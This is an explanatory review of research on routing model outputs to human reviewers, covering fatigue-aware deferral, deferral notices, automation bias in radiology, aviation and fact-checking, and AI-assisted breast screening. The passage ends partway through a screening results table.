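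The software can't observe the clerk's current accuracy, so it estimates it with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. During training, the network learns how accuracy usually changes over a session. In use, it also receives the result of the clerk's most recent checked decision, but a decision can be checked only if the software sent her the case and somebody later established the right answer. A simpler version learns a separate deferral rule for each point in the session.

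The researchers tested the method on recognising objects in small photos, finding signs of disease in chest X-rays, and classifying tweets as hate speech, otherwise offensive, or neither. The table compares the recurrent network with a standard rule that ignores time. It shows the combined performance of the person and model, measured by accuracy for photos and tweets and by AUROC for X-rays.

| Task | Simulated reviewer | Standard rule | Rule that follows the reviewer |
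|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photos | Temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photos | Milder decline | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays | General radiology week | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| X-rays | Emergency department week | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Tweets | Steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Tweets | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Tweets | Improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

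All eight reviewers were simulated, and their chance of being right depended only on when they reviewed a case, not on how difficult it was. The three who reviewed photos were modelled on the accuracy of real online workers, but Mou and colleagues chose those workers from the 18, out of 2,571, whose accuracy had fallen by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. When the researchers replayed the three workers' actual answers, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), although the smallest could be due to chance.

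For X-rays, the researchers took the timing of the decline from the study of trainees' reports, but they amplified its size because a realistic decline was too small to change which cases the software deferred. They invented the patterns for tweets. The method therefore works when a reviewer's accuracy changes a lot, but accuracy changed that much for few of the real workers, and the X-ray result suggests that ordinary fatigue may not justify routing cases differently.

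The reviewer's recent record also mattered less than the usual pattern. In the main photo tests, withholding all feedback worsened results by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the reviewer departed from that pattern, improving results by as much as 0.58 points during a temporary drop in accuracy.

Such a system also reduces human review when reviewers are tired. More of the model's uncertain answers then go unreviewed, and nobody sees the errors among them, even if total errors fall. If the system stops sending cases to a reviewer, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her occasional cases to check. They also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers.

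### Breaks, second reviewers and planted errors

The field evidence offers little support for rules that force frequent breaks. In the English data, specialists recalled more women after a break but found no more cancers, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting specialists work without interruption and choose how long each session lasts. In a comparison they describe, baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes found the same share of simulated threats as those who worked for up to 60 and could take a break when they wished. US airports limited X-ray sessions to 30 minutes, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) at Sandia National Laboratories could not establish where the limit came from. A longer rest may still help, since the trainees' reports improved after the midday break.

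The effect of rotating duties on attention is harder to judge. American airport screeners alternate between X-ray work and other checkpoint tasks, but the comparison of 20- and 60-minute sessions tested session length, not the change of task. Rotation has a clearer rationale as a way to preserve skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Reviewers could similarly process some ordinary cases from start to finish without the model.

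A second reviewer helps only if the two miss different errors. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 9% of errors will get past both. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report earlier work in which pairs searching for rare targets did no better than the stronger member alone, probably because rarity affects both people similarly. Other experiments have found some benefit. Several opinions can also help with difficult judgements, as in the fact-checking experiment, where majority votes were right more often than single ratings.

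Planting known errors in the queue counters the prevalence effect by making errors more common. Airports in many countries do this with software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, planted targets, each followed by feedback, raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant rise in false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem common, not from the feedback.

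Planted cases take time that reviewers could spend on real ones. In the queue of 200 invoices with 12 errors, raising the error rate to 30% would require about 69 planted invoices, adding about a third to the clerks' work. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using reviewers' time. In one, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image, and planted targets filled the time saved. With images resembling tumours, planting raised both detections and false alarms and left sensitivity about the same, so they advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searches in each of their two experiments, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

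Planted errors must also resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues asked people to look for two letters but planted only one of them, people did not get better at detecting the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the letter that was planted more often. An organisation can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so planting errors helps least with new kinds.

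## How does a reviewer respond when the model declines to answer?

Learning that a model has declined to answer can change what a reviewer decides. In one experiment, clinicians who were told that the model had declined left more patients without treatment they needed. In another, the same information made people sorting wildlife photos slightly more accurate, and in a third it made no measurable difference. Most published estimates of how well people and models work together leave this effect out.

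### The assumption behind simulated results

Researchers seldom test a deferral scheme on reviewers who are working under it. They usually collect decisions from people and from a model separately, on the same cases, and then calculate what a given threshold would have produced. If the threshold defers a case, the person's recorded decision counts as the result of the review. The calculation relies on an independence assumption:

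reviewer's accuracy on a deferred case = reviewer's accuracy on the same case with no AI present

The fact-checking results described earlier depend on this assumption, because the raters judged every sentence without knowing which ones a threshold would have sent them. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) also depends on it, because it used decisions that radiologists had made without AI in place of their review of referred mammograms.

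Some studies use simulated human decisions. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) say in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* that this is still standard in research on learning to defer. They instead used real readings from radiologists who had read 324 chest X-rays with and without AI help. But no router had selected those X-rays for the radiologists, so the study still relied on the independence assumption.

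*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulates how emergency clinicians respond to a model's advice. When the model predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had, the simulated clinician always followed it for certain patients, such as elderly ones, and 20% of the time for the rest. When the software hid a prediction, the clinician's original decision stood. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians might read something into a missing alert. Clinicians might also learn that the software hides poor predictions, and then trust the remaining ones too much.

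### An experiment with clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. They wrote up 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, which often results from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The standard treatment is antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient can have several of these conditions or none, so every case required three separate decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the right answers.

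Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers introduced a model that scored each condition from 0 to 100, and randomly split the clinicians into two groups. One group of 125 saw every score. For the other 134 clinicians, the software replaced each wrong score with the message "the model defers to you". Three of the six cases contained at least one wrong score. Before they could continue, clinicians in the deferral group had to select the correct explanation of the message, which was that the model might or might not have predicted the condition and that they should make their own assessment.

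The table covers only the affected decisions, which are those where the model's score was either wrong or right but withheld. About one in ten were the second kind. False negatives are shown as a share of the decisions where the patient needed the treatment, and false positives as a share of those where the patient didn't.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
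| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Wrong scores lowered treatment accuracy from 62% to 50%, and withholding them raised it to 55%. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that deferral made clinicians less accurate overall. But deferral did significantly increase the false negative rate, which is how often clinicians failed to give a needed treatment, from 31% to 42%. This rate was about the same when clinicians saw a wrong score. Jabbour and colleagues consider the increase important because undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment.

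Diagnostic accuracy, their pre-registered main outcome, recovered almost completely. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%. Neither change was significant, but the pair would be expected if clinicians took a deferral as weak evidence that the condition was absent. In the terms used earlier for the invoice clerk, the clinicians' criterion rose while their sensitivity stayed at about 0.9. The treatment decisions fit this explanation less well, because false negatives rose without any fall in false positives.

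The system as a whole still helped. Both groups saw the model's other 107 scores out of 135, which were right 91% of the time. On those decisions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI and 83% in the deferral group. Weighting the two sets of decisions by their size gives an overall accuracy of about 77% with deferral, 75% with every score shown and 73% without AI.

### Why the clinicians undertreated

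One possible reason is that clinicians read the deferral as a negative finding, even though they had selected the correct explanation of what it meant beforehand. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. If the software scores pneumonia at 85 and defers on heart failure, the clinician already has one explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may treat the pneumonia without considering whether the patient also has heart failure.

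The order of the cases could also have contributed. The cases without AI always came first, so if clinicians became hastier during the survey, the resulting errors would look like an effect of the AI. False negatives rose by about ten points in both groups, which fits this explanation. But they fell slightly over the same period on decisions where the model was mostly right, although the model's help may have hidden the effect of haste there.

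The rise in false negatives seemed to depend on experience with decision-support tools. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, the rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral. Among the 78 who had, it rose only from 35% to 37%. Experienced users may better understand what it means when a model defers, but they were also older and more likely to be men and physicians. Profession alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because false negatives rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers didn't test them for significance because the groups were too small. They suggest that formal training with the tool might limit the rise in false negatives.

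The clinicians were also answering an online survey, with no patient at risk. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose the scores to withhold, which made the deferral nearly perfect. An ordinary confidence threshold would show more wrong scores and withhold more correct ones, so the benefit of deferral would probably be smaller in practice.

### An experiment with wildlife photos

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) found that telling people the model had deferred improved their accuracy. Participants judged whether photos from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model deferred photos whose scores fell within a middle range, which the researchers set so that it deferred about 1% of photos, or 1,297 of roughly 150,000 in the test set. The model was right on 97.8% of the photos it kept and 57.7%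 of those it deferred.

The researchers then recruited 198 people online and gave each 80 deferred photos. Twenty photos came with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's answer and 20 with both. The table shows how often people were right. The two approximate figures are calculated from published averages.

| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
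| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice raised accuracy by about three points on average, while showing the model's answer lowered it by more than two, mainly because people followed wrong answers. Bondi and colleagues think people took the notice as a sign that a photo was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure effort or time. They also doubt the results would hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

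The photos were also chosen so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Even if the 3.5-point gain from the notice applied to all 1,297 deferred photos, it would prevent only about 45 errors. The model made about 3,300 errors on the photos it kept, which nobody would review. With so few deferrals, the reviewers' response hardly affects the total number of errors.

### Why the two results can differ

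The photo task has only one question, so when the model defers, the person does the whole task. The clinicians had three questions about each patient and usually still saw the model's scores for some of them, which could make a deferred condition look less important than the others. Jabbour and colleagues therefore argue that results from all-or-nothing deferral don't carry over directly to partial deferral. Many document-reading systems defer in part, so a clerk may see an invoice with the supplier and date filled in and only the amount left blank.

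Doubt also has different consequences in the two tasks. A person who is unsure about a photo can lean towards either answer, but a clinician who is unsure about a treatment may not give it. A notice that makes a case seem harder could therefore lead people to look more carefully at a photo but lead clinicians to withhold treatment. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder after a deferral (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), but they didn't become more accurate.

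The experiments also used different baselines. The clinicians decided their first three cases before they had heard of the model. Bondi and colleagues mixed the photos without a message in with the others, so everyone knew throughout that an AI was involved. Their experiment therefore measured what a notice adds, and it can't show how people would have done with no AI. They also report overall accuracy without separating missed animals from false sightings, so the average could hide an increase in one kind of error.

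*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports a third experiment, which found no effect of the notice. In it, 196 people classified distorted photos of objects such as aeroplanes and bears. The AI had learned which photos people tended to get right, and passed those on. People who knew that the AI had chosen their photos classified 84.5% correctly, and people who got the same kind of photos without knowing it classified 83.7% correctly. A group with randomly chosen photos classified 67.1% correctly, so the improvement came from the choice of photos. The small difference between the first two groups supports the independence assumption, but only weakly. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that 0.8-point difference was about four points either way, so the notice could still have an effect as large as the one in the wildlife experiment.

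### What the notice should tell the reviewer

Little research has tested the wording of deferral notices. The clinicians saw "the model defers to you", and the wildlife notice stated only that the AI model had deferred. Neither message gave a reason or repeated that the deferral was not evidence either way. The clinicians' results suggest that explaining this once at the start may not be enough. A notice could read "Heart failure not assessed: this is not a negative result" each time, but none of these experiments compared wordings. Bondi and colleagues suggest that more detail about the model's uncertainty might also help.

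Leaving out the notice avoids the problem of how to word it, and the people in the object experiment did just as well without one. But this is possible only when the software defers a whole case, because a reviewer will notice if one score out of several is missing.

A notice can also affect how people treat the model's later answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the software displayed "No advice available." on two decisions chosen at random. Before starting, they were told that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

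People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 53.3% of these recommendations, compared with 38.2% in a group that had received advice every time. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1%, compared with 73.4% in the group that always received advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the self-rated experts' higher acceptance to the reduced burden of weighing the AI's advice against their own judgement. However, the comparison group had twice been advised to choose a particular alternative even if their own choice was equally good, which may have made the experts in that group less willing to accept advice. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting it never made a decision worse, but it improved a decision only when the person's first choice was poor. If a model is sometimes confidently wrong, greater acceptance would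 also mean accepting more of its errors.

### What simulations can establish

If future cases resemble the recorded ones, a simulation can estimate results that don't depend on how reviewers react, such as the length of the review queue and the error rate among accepted outputs. It can also compare routing rules, using the same assumption about reviewers for each.

A simulation that assumes a deferral notice doesn't affect reviewers' accuracy can't establish the error rate after review. In the fact-checking experiment, the reviewers' majority vote was 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the 280 queued sentences, so review removed about 30 errors. If a deferral notice lowered the reviewers' accuracy by seven points, the gap between the clinicians' 62% and 55%, review would remove only about 11. If it raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, as with the wildlife photos, review would remove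 about 40. The range shows how much the simulated gain can depend on that assumption, though neither figure is a forecast for fact-checkers.

Researchers can at least report how far reviewers' accuracy could fall before the gain disappeared. Here, that is 10.8 points. To find out whether accuracy does fall, they have to test people who know that the model has deferred. Brown and colleagues propose a clinical trial with three groups: one receives a recommendation for every patient, one has some recommendations withheld, and one works without AI. Having a separate group without AI would also remove the uncertainty about case order in the clinicians' experiment.

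## Do reviewers accept wrong answers that the model shows them?

Reviewers often accept wrong answers, even when they know the model makes mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, unaided raters corrected about 62% of the AI's errors in the queue, while raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning corrected only about 45%. Raters who saw only the evidence the AI had found did slightly better than unaided raters, but this advantage disappeared once the raters had more practice.

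### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it is an error of omission. If the document reader suggests 310.00 for an invoice for 810.00, a clerk who approves the suggestion makes an error of commission. If the software highlights only the amount for checking, and the clerk corrects it but overlooks a wrong bank account number further down, she makes an error of omission.

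The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured both in the 1990s. Skitka reports in *Automation*, a study for NASA, that 80 students flew eight simulated flights each, steering with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

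On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. On average, students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, so they didn't follow the wrong instructions because of an inflated view of its accuracy.

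Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events where it was right, and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 where it was wrong or gave no advice. At those rates, an aid improves overall accuracy if it fails on fewer than about 20% of cases. This threshold is rough, since people may trust an aid less if it fails more often. But the error rate in a review queue can be well above 20%, as it was in the fact-checking experiment (40%). Advice that would help a reviewer across all cases can therefore make them less accurate on the cases in a queue.

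Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which an airliner simulator displayed a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

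A person may accept a wrong answer because she doesn't check the other evidence, checks it but gives it too little weight, or looks at it without taking it in. Aviation Today also suggests that people make less effort when they share a task with a computer, as they do in a group, and that they treat the computer as an authority. These explanations call for different remedies. A reviewer who skips the evidence needs a reason to look at it, but if she has looked and still deferred to the model, she needs a reason to trust her own judgement.

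### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists for commission errors, which are errors of following wrong advice. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

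| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how well they would have rated the same images without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the system was simulated, so the figures don't apply directly to practice.

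A British experiment from 2026 did include readings without AI, and it found a large effect when the AI missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases slightly less closely when they had the tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

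False flags did not cause the same harm. Of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, the readers cleared 21% without the tool and 39% with it. A reader can examine a flagged spot and dismiss it, but nothing directs her to a spot that the tool missed. The lack of flags elsewhere in the image may also have reassured the readers.

In another experiment, wrong AI results did mislead radiologists. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists whether patients needed a follow-up scan after a chest X-ray. When a simulated AI wrongly labeled an image abnormal, unnecessary follow-ups rose from 51% to between 80% and 86%, depending on how the researchers presented the result. When it wrongly labeled a cancer normal, missed cancers rose from 2.7% to between 21% and 33%. The range for missed cancers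 comes from only five radiologists and four X-rays, so its exact values are unreliable.

Radiologists who believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file ordered slightly more unnecessary follow-ups than those who believed it would be deleted (86.0% against 80.5%). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is recorded. An organisation that logs every override should probably tell its reviewers that overrides are part of their job.

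Experienced readers don't accept the model's wrong answers in every study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false AI findings cut the share of healthy scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the false findings, although each group made only 30 such ratings.

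People may also defer to human advice as much as to a machine's. *Do as AI say* reports that physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers were better at overturning an AI's wrong first opinion than a person's, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Replacing the model's suggestion with a colleague's would therefore not stop reviewers from accepting wrong answers.

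### What to show a reviewer

In many of these cases, following the machine is reasonable. When two sources disagree on a yes/no question and a person has no other information, she should go with the more reliable one. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was more accurate than the raters overall but less accurate than they were on the cases sent for review, so a rater who judged it by its overall record would have deferred to it on the wrong cases. Confidence-based review selects the cases where the model's overall record is most misleading.

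Jain and colleagues tested which parts of the AI's work a rater should see on such cases. They divided raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different selections from the AI's output:

- the web searches it had run, with their results
- evidence, meaning word-for-word quotations that it had picked from those results
- its reasoning about each claim in the sentence
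- its verdict
- its confidence score

One of the nine groups saw a "debate", with one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The researchers warned all nine groups that the AI could be misleading.

The table compares three of the groups on the 280 queued sentences. The approximate figure is calculated from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | Right overall | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong |
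|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing raters search results with evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised their overall accuracy. (One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the paper's other results.) Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so most of the benefit cancelled out.

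Over the whole queue, a single rater who sees none of the evidence, reasoning or verdict would correct about 68 AI errors and overturn about 49 correct verdicts. If she saw the evidence, she would correct about 71 errors and overturn about 35 correct verdicts. If she also saw the reasoning and verdict, she would overturn only about 24 correct verdicts but correct only about 50 errors. An organisation that cares mainly about catching errors would therefore do better to show her none of the three than all of them.

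Seeing the AI's verdict lowered raters' accuracy on its errors most when they also saw either its reasoning and evidence or its confidence score. The drop was significant in both cases. Showing the confidence scores did not stop raters from deferring, even though the scores on the sentences the AI got wrong were all 62% or lower. The verdict alone also seemed to lower accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance.

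Two other formats avoided over-reliance, but raters who used them were not significantly more or less accurate than unaided raters. Those who saw only search results were right 68.7% of the time, and those who saw a debate were right 64.9%. The debate had twice as much text as any other format, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored it.

Evidence may help raters because it can be correct even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, the AI might find a page that says a bridge opened in 1932, misread the sentence under review, and call that sentence accurate. A rater who sees the sentence and the quotation from the page can spot the mismatch. But if she sees the AI's verdict first, she may read the quotation as support for it.

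Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias. The researchers offered other raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the AI's errors from about 61% to 67%, so they seem to have tried harder. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those errors than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

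### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues measured the effect on the whole system by collecting more ratings from people who saw the search results and evidence. These raters' majority votes were right on 84.5% of the queue, which brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided votes.

Part of that two-point gain may have come from practice. The 89.3% came from the first round, while the group that produced the 91.3% was open to anyone who had taken part in earlier rounds. In the final round, the researchers compared raters with and without the evidence, all from the same, more practised pool. Single raters without the evidence were right on 74.1% of the queue, up from 67.3%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The combined system scored 90.3% without the evidence and 90.5% with it.

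By then, seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence score, lowered single raters' accuracy on the queue from 74.1% to 70.0%. The combined system's accuracy fell to 88.9%, which means it misjudged about 27 more of the 1,918 sentences than it did with unaided raters. An organisation's regular reviewers are probably more like these practised raters than the newcomers of the first rounds. If so, the organisation may gain little from showing them the model's output, and it should test the effect of doing so again as they improve.

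### Help that makes people repeat the model's errors

Shi and colleagues tried two other forms of help on their 3,957 questions about the oversight of AI. In the first, called Top-N, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The software shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's ranking and confidence so that people would have to choose on the merits. In the second, iterative subtask delegation, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones. It answered those it was confident about and left the rest to people, who could also edit its answers.

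The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three people. For each form of help, it compares that accuracy with the accuracy of the model that provided the help when the model answered alone.

| | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Top-N, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Top-N, questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks, questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

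Overall accuracy barely changed, because people with help did better on the questions that the model got right (by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 points with subtasks). But a review process needs people to correct the model's errors, and they corrected about two fifths fewer with Sonnet's help (roughly 280 of the questions it got wrong, compared with roughly 500 without help). This lowers the score that an ideal router could reach from 78.0% to about 72.5%. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would miss this loss and conclude that the subtask method had helped slightly.

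People also recognised unsafe plans less often when they had help. Unaided, they recognised a household robot's unsafe detailed plans 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help.

Offering alternatives did little to protect people from the model's wrong answers. On two of the datasets, Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another candidate was right. Among people who chose one of the listed candidates, only 11% picked the right one on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which reply in a conversation people preferred. People couldn't see the ranking, but Sonnet's rationale for its top candidate may have been more persuasive than the others. People may also have preferred the same wrong answer for their own reasons.

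The subtask method was meant to leave the difficult parts to people, but it rarely did. On the questions about cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People therefore spent most of their time reviewing the model's answers.

These comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues collected the aided and unaided answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Some groups were also small, with only 11 unaided people judging the robot plans. The models that gave the help could not search the web, while the standalone models could on two of the datasets, which may explain part of a 26-point fall in accuracy with Top-N on factual questions. Still, the drop on questions that the model got wrong was similar for two models and two quite different methods,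 and it matches what Jain and colleagues found with separate groups of raters.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

A common proposal is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique, because it forces people to think through the case themselves. Jain and colleagues cite studies by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as evidence that these techniques can reduce over-reliance. Shi and colleagues suggest trying to have people make an initial judgement in their own setting.

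Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues found no such benefit in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half classified each recording alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

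Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the physicians did worse with the AI than the AI did alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians had done before seeing its answers. The initial classifications did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so the physicians could still judge the recordings, but some gave up correct answers after the AI disagreed.

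Deciding before seeing the AI's answer made no difference to accuracy overall, but in the last block the physicians who did so were less accurate (52%) than those who saw the answer first (65%). Schlicker and colleagues, who had predicted the opposite, suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Those who decided first had become less confident in their initial classifications by the third block, while trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have contributed, since physicians who expect the AI to be nearly always right will take frequent disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes.

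Reviewers' impressions are a poor way to detect that a model is failing. After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The experiment has limits. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, and the AI failed much faster and more completely than most real systems would. The blocks always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so that block's results don't isolate the effect of the wrong answers. The earlier studies used other tasks, and deciding first may work better where people can check the AI's answer against something more definite than a faint murmur.

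From the second block on, the physicians' initial classifications were more accurate than their final ones, which suggests a different use for the first decision. An organisation could record the reviewer's first answer as an independent judgement and send any disagreement with the model to a second person who sees neither answer. This would take extra reviewer time only when the reviewer and the model disagree. Schlicker and colleagues add that making people decide first may help preserve their skills, even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

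### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns human oversight and names automation bias. Jain and colleagues argue for a demanding reading of the Article, under which oversight is effective only if people and AI together do better than either would alone.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of successful oversight: whether people with the AI do better than the AI alone, and whether they do at least as well as people without it. The physicians failed the first test when the AI was reliable and the second when it wasn't. The fact-checking system passed both with evidence-assisted raters. But a system's result can change even if the model doesn't, because a display that helps new reviewers may not help experienced ones.

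## What error rates do these schemes produce in use?

In breast screening, AI can clear most examinations while adding few errors to those radiologists already make. In a test on Norwegian records, the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores contained about 2% of the cancers radiologists had found. They also contained a third of the cancers that appeared between screenings, but radiologists had missed those too. Most of this evidence comes from simulations. In live programmes, radiologists have usually still read the examinations the AI marked as normal, so the results don't directly show what happens when those examinations go unread.

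### How screening programmes discover their errors

Breast screening can help answer this question because many of its errors are eventually discovered. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast), which is called double reading. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. About six in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer.

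A cancer that screening misses may later appear as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening. Programmes can count these cancers after two or three years. Some are not reading errors, because no reader could have seen them on the earlier mammogram.

In screening, sensitivity means the share of cancers that a programme finds, which differs from its meaning in signal detection theory. Specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly clears. Even double reading misses many cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme found between 69.9% and 71.7% of cancers from 2011 to 2016.

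### Simulating a scheme that clears normal mammograms

Leibig and colleagues used German records to simulate a scheme they call decision referral. Their AI scored each examination from 0 to 1 for signs of cancer. If the score was below a lower threshold, the AI cleared the examination as normal. If it was above an upper threshold, a "safety net" classed the examination as suspicious, whatever the radiologist had decided. Between the two thresholds, the radiologist's original decision stood.

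They set the thresholds on one group of records and tested them on 82,851 examinations from two other screening sites. The four referral rows in the table use the same safety net but different lower thresholds.

| Who decides | Correctly cleared by AI as normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
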